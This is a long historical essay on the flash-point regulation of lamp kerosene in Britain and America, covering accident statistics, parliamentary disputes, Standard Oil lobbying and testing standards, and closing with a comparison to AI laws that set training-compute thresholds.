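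This design's great advantage over a higher flash point was that it dealt with broken lamps as well as explosions. According to the handbook, breakages were the main problem. London recorded 456 fires from lamp accidents in 1893, most of which, the handbook says, began when someone knocked over a lamp. Cheap imported lamps had glass or porcelain reservoirs that broke when they fell, and the burning wick could then light even an oil with a high flash point.

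He did know of one true explosion. Three people were sitting around a table when a lamp that had been burning for about five hours blew up without anyone touching it. Glass flew in all directions, but no oil seemed to have spilled, so he concluded that the reservoir had contained only vapour and air. If that was typical, the lamps most likely to explode had far less oil left to spread a fire than a full lamp that fell.

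The plan's weakness was that the council could recommend a lamp but could not make anyone buy or sell it. *Truth* added that no law could keep a safe lamp in good repair or make its owner replace it when it wore out. These are good objections to relying on lamps alone. Oil, by contrast, lasted a household only days or weeks, so a new flash-point limit would have reached every old lamp in the country soon after shops sold their existing stock.

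### Kelvin's rule

The critics' clearest principle came from the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told a parliamentary committee in 1896 that the oil in a lamp should never get as hot as its closed-cup flash point. The legal limit should therefore be higher than any temperature the oil was "likely to reach under ordinary conditions of ordinary use" (Silvanus Thompson, *Life of Lord Kelvin*, 1910).

A lamp that meets the rule should not explode, even with a loose wick and a careless owner, because the oil gives off too little vapour to burn.

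Whether a 73°F flash point satisfied the rule depended on how hot the oil got. The London weather figures that Alexander Cross gave the Commons in 1894, reported in Hansard, provide a minimum for that temperature. Between April and September 1893, the temperature reached 73°F or more on sixty days, about one in three. The shade temperature was between 80 and 90°F on twenty days and between 90 and 103°F on three. By shade temperature alone, an oil that flashed at 100°F would have broken the rule on three days at most.

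These were presumably the highest temperatures of each day, and most people lit their lamps after the day had cooled. But a burning lamp warms its own oil, which matters more than the weather. In a room at 65°F, a lamp that warmed its oil by ten degrees would bring it to 75°F, just above the legal flash point. Reaching 100°F would take 35 degrees of warming.

The German finding that explosions were most violent about 14°F above the flash point strengthens the case for a 100°F flash point. Explosions would be most violent at about 87°F for oil with a 73°F flash point, a temperature a lamp could reach on a summer evening, and at about 114°F for oil with a 100°F flash point.

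In May 1902 the Home Secretary, Charles Ritchie, answered in the Commons that oils with a high flash point were more likely to burn sluggishly and so overheat the lamp (Hansard, 1902). Abel and Redwood had found this with some oils in 1890. If he was right, raising the limit from 73 to 100°F would have increased the safety margin by less than 27 degrees, because the new oil would also have made the lamp hotter.

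But an oil's flash point depends mostly on its lightest part, and sluggish burning comes from its heaviest part. A refiner could therefore raise the flash point by leaving out naphtha, without adding heavy oil. Standard Oil already sold White Rose, a brand that flashed at 105°F.

The government also bought safer oil for itself. Lloyd writes that it required a flash point of 105°F for the navy and 145°F for lighthouses, and Abel admitted to the committee that he had advised the War Office to use oil of 100 or 105°F in barrack rooms. A public department could reasonably pay extra for a margin of safety, but, as *Truth* pointed out, a lamp was more dangerous in a crowded tenement than in a barrack room under military discipline.

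Kelvin overstated the case when he said no lamp design could solve the problem, since a sealed wick tube would have prevented many explosions. His rule also barely applies to a lamp that falls and breaks. Some evidence on such accidents comes from June 1894, when insurance companies in Edinburgh and Glasgow heated American and Scottish oil to 88°F and threw a lighted match into each. The American oil blazed up at once, while the Scottish oil put the match out.

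A burning wick is harder to put out than a match, and spilled oil soaks into carpets and clothes, which act as wicks. So the safer oil would not have prevented every fire from a broken lamp, but it might have slowed the flames and given people time to get away. It would have lost that advantage if the lamp had already heated it past 100°F. The argument about both kinds of accident therefore depended on the temperature inside a burning lamp.

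### London's rising count

Figures from both sides of the dispute fit together fairly well.

| Year | Lamp accidents or fires in London | Fatal accidents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 45 | | Truth |
| 1890 | 271 | | Truth |
| 1893 | 456 | | *Petroleum* |
| 1894 | | 27 | *Petroleum* |
| 1895 | 473 | | Truth |
| 1898 | | 34 | Hansard |
| 1899 | | 23 | Hansard |

The 1879 Act, which Truth blamed for the increase, cannot explain a tenfold rise because it left roughly the same oil on sale. The fastest growth in the table came between 1890 and 1893, when the count rose by two-thirds and the legal limit did not change.

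Thompson writes that London's paraffin fires "went up to 50 per cent" between 1881 and 1891. He apparently means that they rose by half, since kerosene never caused close to half of the city's fires. If so, the 271 fires in 1890 imply about 180 in 1881, little more than a year after the new law took effect. Most of the fourfold increase would therefore have happened under the old law.

A simpler explanation is that Londoners were burning much more oil. Kerosene was cheap and its use was spreading, and ten times as many lamps would have produced ten times as many accidents even if each lamp was as safe as before. The oil could also have become more dangerous while staying legal, if refiners had learned to keep its flash point closer to the legal minimum. Separating these explanations would have required knowing how many gallons were sold in London each year and the flash point of a representative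 sample of that oil.

Officials may also have changed how they counted lamp accidents. In February 1891 an MP asked how many fires petroleum and faulty lamps had caused the previous year. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Henry Matthews, replied that nobody had to report such fires to his department. As newspapers and coroners took more interest in lamp oil, firemen may have become more likely to record a lamp as the cause.

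In 1894 lamp accidents started 27 of London's 73 fatal fires and killed 32 people. Kelvin said that paraffin lamps had caused a quarter of the city's fire deaths in a year, which he called "terrible". But these figures do not show how much of the harm better oil would have prevented.

### London, Liverpool and Glasgow

A comparison between cities gave the critics better evidence. According to Lloyd, kerosene caused 19.3 per cent of the fires in London in about 1893, 13.24 per cent in Liverpool and only 1.7 per cent in Glasgow. London and Liverpool burned mainly cheap American oil, while Glasgow burned mainly Scottish oil, whose refiners had agreed among themselves not to sell oil with a flash point below 100°F.

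The gap is very large, but these are shares of all fires, not accidents per lamp or per gallon. Whatever oil a city burned, lamps would have caused a smaller share of its fires if most homes were lit with gas or if it had many factory fires. Lloyd doesn't give the number of lamps or the amount of oil burned.

London and Liverpool burned much the same oil, yet London's share was nearly one and a half times Liverpool's. Differences in lamps, housing or record-keeping could evidently change the figure by that much.

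They would have had to move it much further to explain Glasgow, because Liverpool's share was almost eight times as high. If the oil made no difference, Glaswegians must have used far fewer lamps than people in Liverpool, handled them far more safely, or had many more fires of other kinds. Any of these is possible, and together they might explain the gap. Still, the comparison makes it likely that the oil played some part, and it was up to the other side to find the missing numbers.

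Colonel Vivian Majendie, the Chief Inspector of Explosives, had toured Britain, the Continent and America with Redwood to study petroleum, but he had not looked closely at lamp accidents. In 1894 Captain Hope, the MP for the shale-oil county of Linlithgow, asked him whether he knew that Scotland had few of them. Majendie said he had no statistics and knew only what he had learned from newspapers and from people who had studied the subject more closely. Hope then asked whether he had looked into the frequency of lamp accidents in America. Truth quotes him as replying, "Not lamp accidents, I think, at all."

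Poverty also made the comparison harder. MPs on both sides described the poor as the main buyers of lamp oil. Poor families also bought the cheapest lamps, including tiny penny lamps, and lived in crowded rooms where someone could easily knock a lamp over. *Petroleum* mentions a three-year-old who burned to death while playing with a penny lamp. If the cheapest oil usually went into the cheapest lamps, someone reading an accident count could blame the oil for accidents the lamp caused, or the other way round.

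### The Select Committee, 1894 to 1898

Local sections of the Society of Chemical Industry in Glasgow and Manchester passed resolutions supporting a higher flash point. When an MP raised the resolutions in December 1893, H. H. Asquith, then Home Secretary, answered that competent authorities and "conflicting interests" disagreed, according to Hansard. Two months later Hope asked for an inquiry into the flash point, and Asquith said that a committee would have to consider all of petroleum law.

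This made the inquiry slower, because the committee had to study the storage, sale and transport of every inflammable liquid as well as household lamps. It sat, with interruptions, until 1898. Its members that year included Jesse Collings and Sir Edward Hill, who defended the 73°F limit in the Commons, and Alexander Ure, Harold Reckitt and Jasper Tully, who wanted 100°F.

Most of what follows about the witnesses comes from Truth, which quoted the official record but chose the passages that hurt Standard Oil.

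Charles Chandler, the Columbia chemist who had condemned New York's kerosene 25 years earlier, testified against raising the limit. He said that he had been planning a holiday in Europe and that Standard Oil had asked him to give evidence. A member then read him a passage from his 1871 report, in which he had written that "the cupidity of the refiner" led him to put naphtha into kerosene regardless of the explosions that followed. Chandler called this "a reckless statement" from his days as a reformer and admitted that he had never publicly withdrawn it before.

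Chandler reversed his position after twenty-five years, during which American refining had also changed, but Truth mentions no new experiment behind the reversal. He seems to have withdrawn a judgement about refiners' motives, and those motives have little bearing on whether oil that flashes at 73°F is safe in a lamp. His evidence is therefore weak support for either side.

Paul Babcock, a Standard Oil director, testified that its 73-degree brands, Tea Rose and Royal Daylight, were as safe as White Rose. Ure produced a card that the Anglo-American Oil Company, Standard's British branch, had just issued. It advertised White Rose as the safest petroleum lamp oil in the world, which families could burn with the same confidence as gas. Babcock dismissed this as "merely advertising bunkum" and suggested that Anglo-American had simply bought the oil from his company. But Standard owned all of Anglo-American's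 shares, and the barrel pictured on the card carried the name of a refinery that Babcock managed.

The card shows that what the company told its customers contradicted what it told Parliament, but not which statement was true. A firm might exaggerate the safety of its more expensive brand as readily as that of its cheaper one.

Redwood's evidence matters more because he knew the subject thoroughly and was defending 73°F. He agreed that "a considerable proportion of the lamp accidents which occur would not happen" if people burned only oil with a flash point of 120°F, or even 100°F. He also accepted that 100°F oil must in one sense be safer than 73°F oil, but he still thought 73°F was high enough for public safety.

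That is consistent, since someone can believe that a rule would prevent accidents and still think it costs too much. But after Redwood's answer, both sides accepted that the flash point had some effect on accidents. They still disagreed about how large the effect was and whether it was worth the price, and neither side had good numbers on either question.

Kelvin, Attfield and the chemists Henry Roscoe and William Ramsay argued for a higher limit. So did Dmitri Mendeleev, the chemist known for the periodic table, though he represented the Russian government and its petroleum industry, which hoped to take business from the Americans. Roscoe thought American refiners sent oil like Tea Rose to Britain only because the legal flash point there was so low.

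Some traders, like Mendeleev, were not independent. George Base, a large oil dealer from Norwich, testified in support of the existing limit. Under questioning, he said he had a printed agreement, which he could end whenever he liked, to sell only American oil. The only benefit he could name was "the larger volume of business".

In 1898 the committee recommended a flash point of 100°F in Abel's cup. Thompson says it did so "rather reluctantly" and mainly because of Kelvin. That July an MP named Ascroft asked the government for a one-clause bill to carry out the recommendation. Sir Matthew White Ridley, the Home Secretary, replied that the report had not yet gone out to members. He also refused, according to Hansard, to find time for a private member's bill limited to twelve months, though a one-year trial would at least have produced some evidence.

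### Who wanted the bill of 1899

Reckitt's bill to raise the limit to 100°F came before the Commons in March 1899. The Spectator, a weekly magazine, wrote ten days later that the decision involved "a possible monopoly of the supply of safe oils", worth many millions.

American exporters would have lost the most from the bill. By Henry Kimber's figures, it would have restricted about 96 million gallons a year, much of it American. Standard Oil would have had to remove more naphtha, which then had few buyers, and it said this would raise the price of kerosene.

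Scottish and Russian producers stood to gain from a higher limit, because much of their oil already passed at 100°F. Opponents of the bill called it disguised protection for Scottish refiners. The Scots had complained for years, but T. Graham Young, whose father had founded the Scottish oil industry, wrote in 1894 that an agreement with foreign producers was generally understood to prevent the companies from campaigning for a higher limit. He said he had a letter confirming it. If he was right, the largest Scottish firms had agreed not to seek the change in the law that would have helped them most.

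Shopkeepers depended on their oil suppliers. *Truth* says that Standard sent petition forms to every oil retailer in the country. Tully told the Commons that some Irish dealers had heard they would get no more oil unless they collected signatures. This accusation came from a committed opponent, and many shopkeepers would have signed anyway because they had reason to fear a shortage and higher prices.

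Poor households had the strongest honest case against the bill. Experts at the insurers' experiment in 1894 put the cost of making American oil safe at about a farthing (a quarter of a penny) per gallon. That would have come to thirteen pence a year for a family that burned a gallon a week, and £100,000 a year for the whole country, on 96 million gallons.

Speakers at the Society of Chemical Industry estimated in 1892 that lamp accidents killed about 300 people a year in England and Wales. If a 100°F limit had prevented a third of those deaths, it would have cost about £1,000 for each life saved. But the estimates of deaths and cost both came from people who favoured the higher limit, and the farthing covers only refining. If the Americans had cut their shipments instead, the producers of safe oil would have had to make up a shortfall nearly three times the amount of safe oil Britain then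 used. Prices could have risen by far more than a farthing while those producers increased supply.

Few people seem to have argued for a number in the middle. According to *Petroleum*, a bill of 1871 had originally set a closed-cup limit of 85°F, and later attempts to put 82°F into law had also failed. Either limit would have kept the most volatile lamp oils off the market while being easier for the Americans to meet than 100°F. By the 1890s each side had a number with a history behind it, and they argued over which was the real one.

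The Commons rejected the bill by 244 votes to 159. *Life of Lord Kelvin* attributes the defeat mainly to a promise from Collings, the Home Office minister, that the government would bring in its own bill on the whole subject. Unsure members could therefore vote against this bill and still support reform.

Lobbying may also have influenced the result. The Spectator reported that people working for the interested companies had "buttonholed Members, argued with Members, and persuaded Members" to an unusual degree, and suspected that this had made ministers more reluctant to act. It did not accuse anyone of bribery, and it treated the Russian and Scottish producers, as well as the Americans, as would-be monopolists.

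### What became of the promise

Two days after the vote, Collings told the Commons that the government would introduce its bill as soon after Easter as possible, according to Hansard. A week after the vote, he cited the promised bill in reply to the London County Council's Fire Brigade Committee, which wanted London to ban any oil with a flash point below 100°F. In April he had nothing to add. By June Ridley could not say when a bill would appear or what it would contain. In March 1902 Tully asked when the government would be ready to raise the limit to 100°F, and Ritchie replied that "the answer is in the negative".

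The critics suspected that Home Office staff had decided against the change long before. *Truth* quotes August Dupré, the department's chemical adviser, as telling a meeting at Sutton in November 1897 that anyone who expected a higher flash point was "very much mistaken", because Parliament would not upset the trade in that way. The Select Committee had not yet reported. When Tully complained about the speech in 1902, Aretas Akers-Douglas, by then Home Secretary, said that Tully had misquoted remarks from a discussion at a local scientific society, and that Dupré had nothing to explain (Hansard, 1902). Tully's version did make Dupré sound as if he were announcing a policy, whereas the version in *Truth* has him correctly predicting what Parliament would do.

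Majendie's successor, Captain Thomson, wrote a handbook on petroleum for local inspectors with Redwood. According to *Truth*, they also used it to defend the 73°F limit and to observe that more people died from falling downstairs than from lamp accidents. The comparison may well have been true, but it is a poor argument, because a change in the oil might still have prevented some lamp deaths.

By 1911 the Home Office had appointed Redwood, now Sir Boverton, as its adviser on petroleum. Truth acknowledged his great ability but objected that he had opposed a higher limit for too long to be a safe guide. That objection seems right. The department needed an expert on oil, and few people in Britain knew more about it than Redwood, but it could have taken his advice on refining and storage and asked somebody else to review a limit he had spent decades defending.

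### Inquests and small numbers

Fatal lamp accidents in London fell from 34 in 1898 to 23 in 1899. The London County Council's Public Control Committee thought this was probably because Londoners were burning more high-flash Russian oil and less low-flash American oil. Ridley replied that the committee's report did not contain enough data to support this (Hansard, 1900).

He was right about the statistics. If the risk had been the same in both years, chance would have produced a gap that large nearly one time in five. Russian oil may have saved lives in 1899, but two years of figures were not enough to establish that.

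A fire in Hackney Road on 19 April 1902 began when a lamp tipped over, and it killed seven children and young people. The oil flashed at 88°F, which was above the legal minimum of 73°F but below the higher minimum that the Commons had rejected. Ritchie answered that the lamp and the oil were very hot by then, and that any ordinary lamp oil would probably have caught fire. He may have been right, but he gave no temperature for the oil.

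In the same answer, Ritchie responded to an MP's claim that low-flash oil had caused 26 fatal accidents in the previous year. He pointed out that nobody knew the flash point in 12 of those cases and that it was over 100°F in 2. That leaves 12 accidents with oil known to flash at 100°F or below.

Twelve of the 14 known cases involved the less safe oil, but Kimber's figures suggest that most of the oil in Britain was of this kind. Leaving out the liquids too volatile to count as lamp oil, about a quarter flashed above 100°F. If the flash point made no difference, three or four of the 14 accidents should have involved this safer oil. The actual number was two. This slightly supports the critics, but chance would produce a number that low or lower about one time in four. London may also have burned a smaller share of the safer oil than the country as a whole, in which case even this small difference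 could disappear.

Juries were less cautious about blaming the oil. In May 1902 an inquest jury blamed Tea Rose oil for deaths at Lever Street, in the London district of St Luke's. The Home Office replied that when a lamp breaks it is very difficult to tell what part the oil played (Hansard, 1902). The local MP then asked for an inquiry independent of the Home Office. Ritchie, the Home Secretary, said he was considering whether an inquiry might be possible. His department had meanwhile printed many leaflets on lamp care.

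### The figures nobody collected

A well-designed inquiry could have settled most of this within a year or two, with instruments that every petroleum inspector already had.

The cheapest test would have been to put thermometers in the reservoirs of common lamps and burn them for an evening, in cool and warm rooms, with each of the main brands of oil. This would have tested Kelvin's rule directly and shown whether high-flash oil heated a lamp enough to cancel out the advantage of its higher flash point, as Ritchie suggested.

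For each accident, an inspector needed to record the type of lamp, whether it had exploded or fallen, and the flash point of any oil left in the household's can, since the oil in the lamp had usually burned. Officials recorded some of this for deaths, but there were too few to learn much from. London had more than 450 lamp accidents a year. Suppose that a quarter of the city's lamp oil flashed above 100°F and that this oil was half as likely to cause an accident. It would then have been involved in about 15 per cent of accidents instead of 26 per cent. Flash points from about 110 accidents, a quarter of one year's total, would usually have been enough to detect the difference.

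Inspectors would also have had to visit homes without accidents to learn which oils and lamps people normally used. Without that information, nobody could say whether Tea Rose turned up at so many inquests because it was dangerous or because so many people bought it. By the same reasoning, a list of harmful incidents involving AI models above some compute threshold would not show that the threshold identifies dangerous models, unless someone also knew how much people were using the models above and below it.

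Glasgow was the best place to test whether the flash point predicted lamp accidents. American oil was selling increasingly well in Scotland because it was cheap, so some Glasgow families must have burned it while their neighbours burned Scottish oil. Comparing households in the same streets, with similar lamps and the same fire brigade, would have removed most of the differences that made Glasgow hard to compare with London.

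## After 1900: safer oil, motor fuel and laws that outlived the lamp

Britain's legal flash point stayed at 73°F after the Commons rejected the bill of 1899, but some of the oil still became safer. Motor cars ran on gasoline (petrol in Britain), so refiners could earn more by selling the lightest part of crude oil to motorists than by leaving it in kerosene. Over the same decades, gas and electric light replaced many oil lamps. The oil laws and the inspectors' offices often outlasted the problem they were created to address.

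### The price of naphtha

James Duce, Colorado's oil inspector, showed how far the refiner's incentive had changed. He took the bulk prices in his report to the governor, *Official Report of the State Inspector of Oils* (1914), from a speech by the secretary of the National Petroleum Association, a trade group.

| Product | Cents a gallon, 1880 | Cents a gallon, 1909 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp oil | 8 | 6 |
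| Gasoline | 2 | 9 |
| Naphtha | 2 | 7 |
| Benzine | 2 | 7 |

In 1880 a refiner gained 12 cents by leaving two gallons of naphtha in a fifty-gallon barrel of kerosene. In 1909 doing so cost him 2 cents, or 6 cents if he could have sold the naphtha as gasoline.

The secretary went too far in concluding that nobody could ever again use naphtha to adulterate lamp oil, since prices can change back and a careless worker can still contaminate a tank. But Duce agreed that refiners now made every effort to remove the light oils. Inspection fees paid for Duce's office, so he had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

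Refineries' product mix changed more slowly than prices did. According to *The Output of Individual Manufacturing Industries* (Fabricant, 1940), lamp oil fell from 63 per cent of American refinery output in 1899 to 38 per cent in 1909, 15 per cent in 1919 and 5 per cent in 1937. Gasoline and the other light products rose from 12 per cent in 1909 to 27 per cent in 1919 and 50 per cent in 1937.

Simple distillation seldom got more than 10 per cent gasoline out of crude oil, and a better version got 25 per cent at most. From 1914, refiners also used cracking, which breaks heavy molecules into lighter ones and raised the maximum to between 60 and 65 per cent. Princeton University's *Burton Oil* recounts that William Burton and other engineers developed such methods for the car market while electric light was threatening the industry's original business.

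For Britain, the evidence of safer oil comes from one passage in Truth. Its writer reported in 1911 that a chemist friend knew of recent samples of the Tea Rose brand that flashed at 78 or 79°F, up from nearly 73°F in the past. He did not say how many samples there were. He was attacking Standard Oil, so his favourable report on its oil is more believable. But the improvement also suited his argument, because the company had told Parliament that removing naphtha would raise the price of kerosene and was now removing some for its own benefit.

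Five or six degrees is a small improvement. At the rate Shepherd and Perez measured, reducing the oil's naphtha content by about one percentage point would achieve it. In a lamp that warmed its oil to 75°F, the change could have prevented an explosion, but in one that reached 85°F, both versions would have given off flammable vapour. Tea Rose's flash point was still more than twenty degrees below the 100°F that the select committee had recommended in 1898.

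Parliament did not act. Truth complained that every member of the Liberal Cabinet who had been in the Commons in 1899 had voted for the 100°F bill but did nothing about it in office. The Home Office instead appointed a committee on storing and transporting petrol. The department had good reason to study petrol, because it gives off flammable vapour in any weather and people were storing more of it each year, but the magazine considered the committee a diversion.

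### Fewer lamps

Truth also wrote that lamp accidents were falling, but gave no figures. Nobody seems to have published a continuous count after 1900, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the fall came from better oil and how much from fewer lamps. The timing and the type of accident still give some idea of each one's share.

The rise in deaths may have stopped before motor fuel could have had much effect, since few people in Britain owned a car by 1902. Fatal lamp accidents in London fell between 1898 and 1899. When an MP spoke in May 1902 of an increasing number of deaths from low-flash oil, Charles Ritchie, the Home Secretary, replied that the statistics made this doubtful (Hansard, 1902).

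Most lamp accidents in London happened when a lamp fell, and a slightly higher flash point would have prevented few of these. A family that changed to gas or electric light could no longer have an oil-lamp accident at all. If, for example, one accident in five depended on the naphtha in the oil, removing the naphtha would have prevented a fifth of the accidents, while halving the number of lamps would have prevented half.

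In towns, then, the disappearance of lamps probably explains most of the long-term fall. But gas and electric companies needed many customers close together to make a profit, as the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Camphene to Kerosene Lamps* explains, so American farmers and small towns went on burning kerosene for decades. Safer oil probably mattered more there, because people kept using lamps.

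Kerosene remained in use. By Fabricant's figures, American refineries made twice as many gallons of illuminating oil in 1937 as in 1899. But they exported much of their kerosene, and people also burned it in stoves and tractors.

In Britain, the danger shifted from lamps to heaters. Paraffin heaters caused 2,988 fires in England and Wales in 1960 and 3,004 in 1961, a Home Office minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1963). A sample of the reports suggested rather fewer than 30 deaths in each year. In 1892, lamp accidents were estimated to kill about 300 people a year in the same area. Both figures are rough, but deaths from kerosene had evidently fallen a long way, even though it still caused thousands of fires a year.

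### What Colorado's inspectors did next

Colorado's legislature created its oil inspector's office in 1899 to keep dangerous kerosene out of lamps. The office charged a tenth of a cent on every gallon, without the quantity discounts that had caused trouble in Iowa. In 1909 the legislature extended inspection to gasoline.

Motor fuel changed the finances of the state oil inspector's office. The office inspected about 3.4 million gallons in the year from February 1900 and 25.4 million in 1916. The *Official Report of the State Inspector of Oils* (Duce, 1916) lists 33.4 million gallons of gasoline inspected in the two years to November 1916 and only 11.5 million of kerosene, so three-quarters of the fees came from motor fuel.

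Over those two years the office collected $43,712.55. It spent $15,293.73, including $4,000 on a new laboratory, and the state kept the remaining $28,418.82. The 5.5 million gallons of kerosene used in Colorado in 1916 were worth about $5,500 in fees, not quite enough to cover the office's salaries and expenses, which averaged about $5,650 a year.

Duce had seen by 1914 that the law no longer fitted the trade. He could block the sale of a kerosene only if it contained "too great a quantity of light, expensive oils", which refiners no longer wanted to leave in. Customers were complaining about dirty kerosene, but he had no power over that. When he investigated, he usually found that the shopkeeper had stored the oil in a dirty tank.

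Colorado's limit had never been strict. It was a fire test of 110°F, which the trade association treated as equal to an open-cup flash point of 80°F, the lowest in its list of state laws. If the state's kerosene was as free of light oils as Duce believed, that was due more to the price of gasoline than to the law.

Several railways had never obeyed the law. They had been bringing in uninspected oil for lighting since 1899, and Duce was still negotiating with them in early 1914. He asked for the power to seize uninspected oil and to examine transport companies' books.

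Much of his new work protected motorists from fraud. One gasoline "improver" cost $4.50 a gallon, and its makers promised a 30 per cent saving in fuel. Tests showed a saving of 25.6 per cent, all of it from adjusting the engine's fuel feed properly. The liquid was ordinary gasoline at twenty times the normal price. A cheaper rival was one-quarter kerosene, so at least one seller was now adulterating gasoline with kerosene.

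A 1915 law banned such products unless the office had approved the label. Duce reported that his laboratory examined dozens of them, including mothballs "guaranteed" to increase an engine's power by up to 50 per cent, and found no merit in any. His two inspectors were also supposed to check more than 12,000 fuel pumps for short measure, which he admitted was impossible.

This was useful work, but it mostly saved people money, whereas the original law was meant to save lives. The state also had a reason to keep charging the fee whether or not lamp oil was dangerous, since it received almost two-thirds of what the office collected. Similarly, an AI regulator that charged for each model it tested could have a financial reason to keep testing after the test had stopped identifying dangerous models.

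### How laboratories came to agree

In 1914 American oil laws were still hard to compare. The trade association's list, which Duce reprinted, converted every state's limit to a flash point in Tagliabue's open cup, and the results ranged from 80 to 134°F. Some conversions contradicted each other, with 105°F in Elliott's closed cup converted to 134°F for Iowa but 95°F for North Dakota.

The same pages include results from 1877 that show why a fixed conversion between open-cup and closed-cup readings fails. Frederick Abel had tested 1,000 samples in both an open cup and his closed one. The readings differed by 25 to 29 degrees for 968 samples of export oil, but by 20 to 25 degrees for 32 samples of "Water White", a more refined grade. This fits what Kuchta and Burgess later found with blends.

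Technical societies solved the problem by agreeing on complete test methods. In 1918 the American Society for Testing Materials (ASTM), whose committees write standards for industry, approved a test using a closed version of Tagliabue's cup. It was the society's first standard flash test, according to Koehler Instrument's *The Development of Flash Point Testing*. In 1921 the society added a German closed cup, the Pensky-Martens, and another open cup. One instrument could not test every liquid, because thick ones, for example, need stirring.

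The society still revises the 1918 test. Under ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Flash Point by Tag Closed Cup Tester* (2022), the tester cools the sample to at least 18°F below its expected flash point and measures 50 millilitres into the cup. For an oil like kerosene, he then heats the sample by 1°C (about 2°F) a minute. Starting 9°F below the expected flash point, he dips a small flame into the vapour for one second at each degree Fahrenheit. If the oil flashes on the first dip, he throws the sample away and starts again with a fresh one at a lower temperature. This rule addresses the problem testers in India had with warm oil.

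The tester also corrects for air pressure, because liquids flash at lower temperatures in thin air. He adds 0.06°F for every millimetre of mercury below 760, or about 8°F in Denver, where the pressure is around 630 millimetres. The correction lets laboratories in Denver and New York get the same result for the same oil. But the uncorrected reading is a better guide to the safety of a lamp in Denver, because the lamp burns at the lower pressure.

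ASTM also specifies how much disagreement to expect. Repeatability is the largest difference that one operator, testing the same material twice with the same apparatus, should normally get. Reproducibility is the equivalent for two operators in different laboratories. In both cases, a larger difference should occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The formulas for oils in kerosene's range, in degrees Celsius, are:

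repeatability = 0.0685 × (x − 20)

reproducibility = 0.0318 × (x + 60)

Here x is the average of the two results. For an oil that flashes at 100°F (about 38°C), repeatability is about 2°F (1.2°C) and reproducibility is between 5 and 6°F (3.1°C). These figures come from a 2019 trial in which eleven laboratories tested the same eight fuels and solvents.

Suppose a refinery measures a flash point of 102°F for a batch of oil and a state laboratory measures 98°F. The four-degree gap is within the normal range, so neither side has grounds to accuse the other of cheating. If the state measures 92°F, someone has probably made a mistake or tested different oil. Each laboratory can then check its apparatus with a liquid whose flash point is known, as it must do at least once a year anyway. If the two still disagree, a manual test overrules an automatic one. When a Boston fire marshal and a state inspector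 disagreed about similar samples in 1888, they had no normal range to help them judge whether the gap was significant.

Agreed methods could settle whether someone had measured an oil correctly, but not what the limit should be. A legislature still has to decide whether to condemn an oil that tests at 98°F under a 100°F limit, when another laboratory might easily pass it. ASTM also warns that a flash point alone cannot measure the risk of fire in real conditions. Disputes may have faded after 1918 partly because fewer people were burning lamp oil.

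### Laws still on the books

Oklahoma's 115°F flash test is in the state constitution, but the legislature can replace it with an ordinary law because the Oklahoma Constitution's *Section XX-2* begins "Until changed by the Legislature". The section does not specify an instrument for the test.

New York kept its 100°F limit but replaced Elliott's cup. New York State Senate's *Standard and storage of illuminating oils* now requires testing with the Tag closed tester, using the method the American Society for Testing Materials has adopted. Selling or possessing lamp oil that fails carries a penalty of $100 for each day of the violation. The section does not apply in New York City, the only place where officials were known to be enforcing the limit in 1902.

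Referring to the society's method makes the test in New York's law easier to keep up to date, though only the legislature can change the 100°F limit. The section doesn't say which edition of the method applies. If a court took it to mean the latest one, a technical committee could make the law stricter or looser without a vote by the legislature, much as a change of test cup relaxed Britain's limit in 1868. An AI law that referred to a regularly updated test would carry the same risk, so someone would need to check whether each update had in effect moved the threshold.

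The UK's *Petroleum (Consolidation) Act 1928* specified the whole instrument. Abel's cup had to be two inches wide and 2.2 inches deep, each within a twentieth of an inch. The tip of the wire marking the oil level had to be 0.7 inches below the rim, within five thousandths of an inch. An ivory bead on the lid showed the correct size for the test flame.

The tester brought the oil to about 60°F and began testing at 66°F, seven degrees below the 1879 limit. At each degree he drew the slide open slowly over three beats of a metronome and closed it on the fourth. If he had no metronome, he could count the swings of a 24-inch pendulum.

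The Act let the Board of Trade, the government department that kept a model of the apparatus, approve another way of heating the water bath, and it let testers fit a stirrer for thick liquids. But the Act itself set the dimensions and the procedure, so improving them would ordinarily have meant going back to Parliament. Owners could keep using an Abel tester built to the 1879 specification if the Board had checked and stamped it.

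## 2023 to 2026: AI laws that count training compute

Since October 2023, the United States government, the European Union, California and New York have all used training compute to decide which AI models come under special rules. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American ones are 10^26. A developer can still sell a model that crosses a threshold but has to report it, test it or publish documents about it, whereas most American states banned the sale of lamp oil that failed its flash-point test.

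### The American order of 2023

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order also covered companies that hosted very large clusters of chips. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

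At full speed, a cluster of that size would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Training rarely uses more than about half of a chip's peak speed, so three weeks is more realistic. The government would have known about any hosted machine that could train a reportable model in three weeks, regardless of what the developer reported.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order still showed that a government could administer such reports, though nobody had learned how accurate they would be if a company had something to hide. Congress had not replaced the order by early December 2026, although members had proposed several bills.

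### The European Union's 10^25

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text with amendments to July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then classes the model as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could spread widely and harm public health, safety or society as a whole.

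The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve their chips in advance, they may have to give notice before training starts. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

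These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests if it supplies evidence, such as benchmark results, but it cannot argue that its safeguards make a capable model harmless. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

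The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for doing this with ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. One obstacle is that the model must first count as general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the compute criterion but generates proteins instead, so the Commission would have to treat it as an exception.

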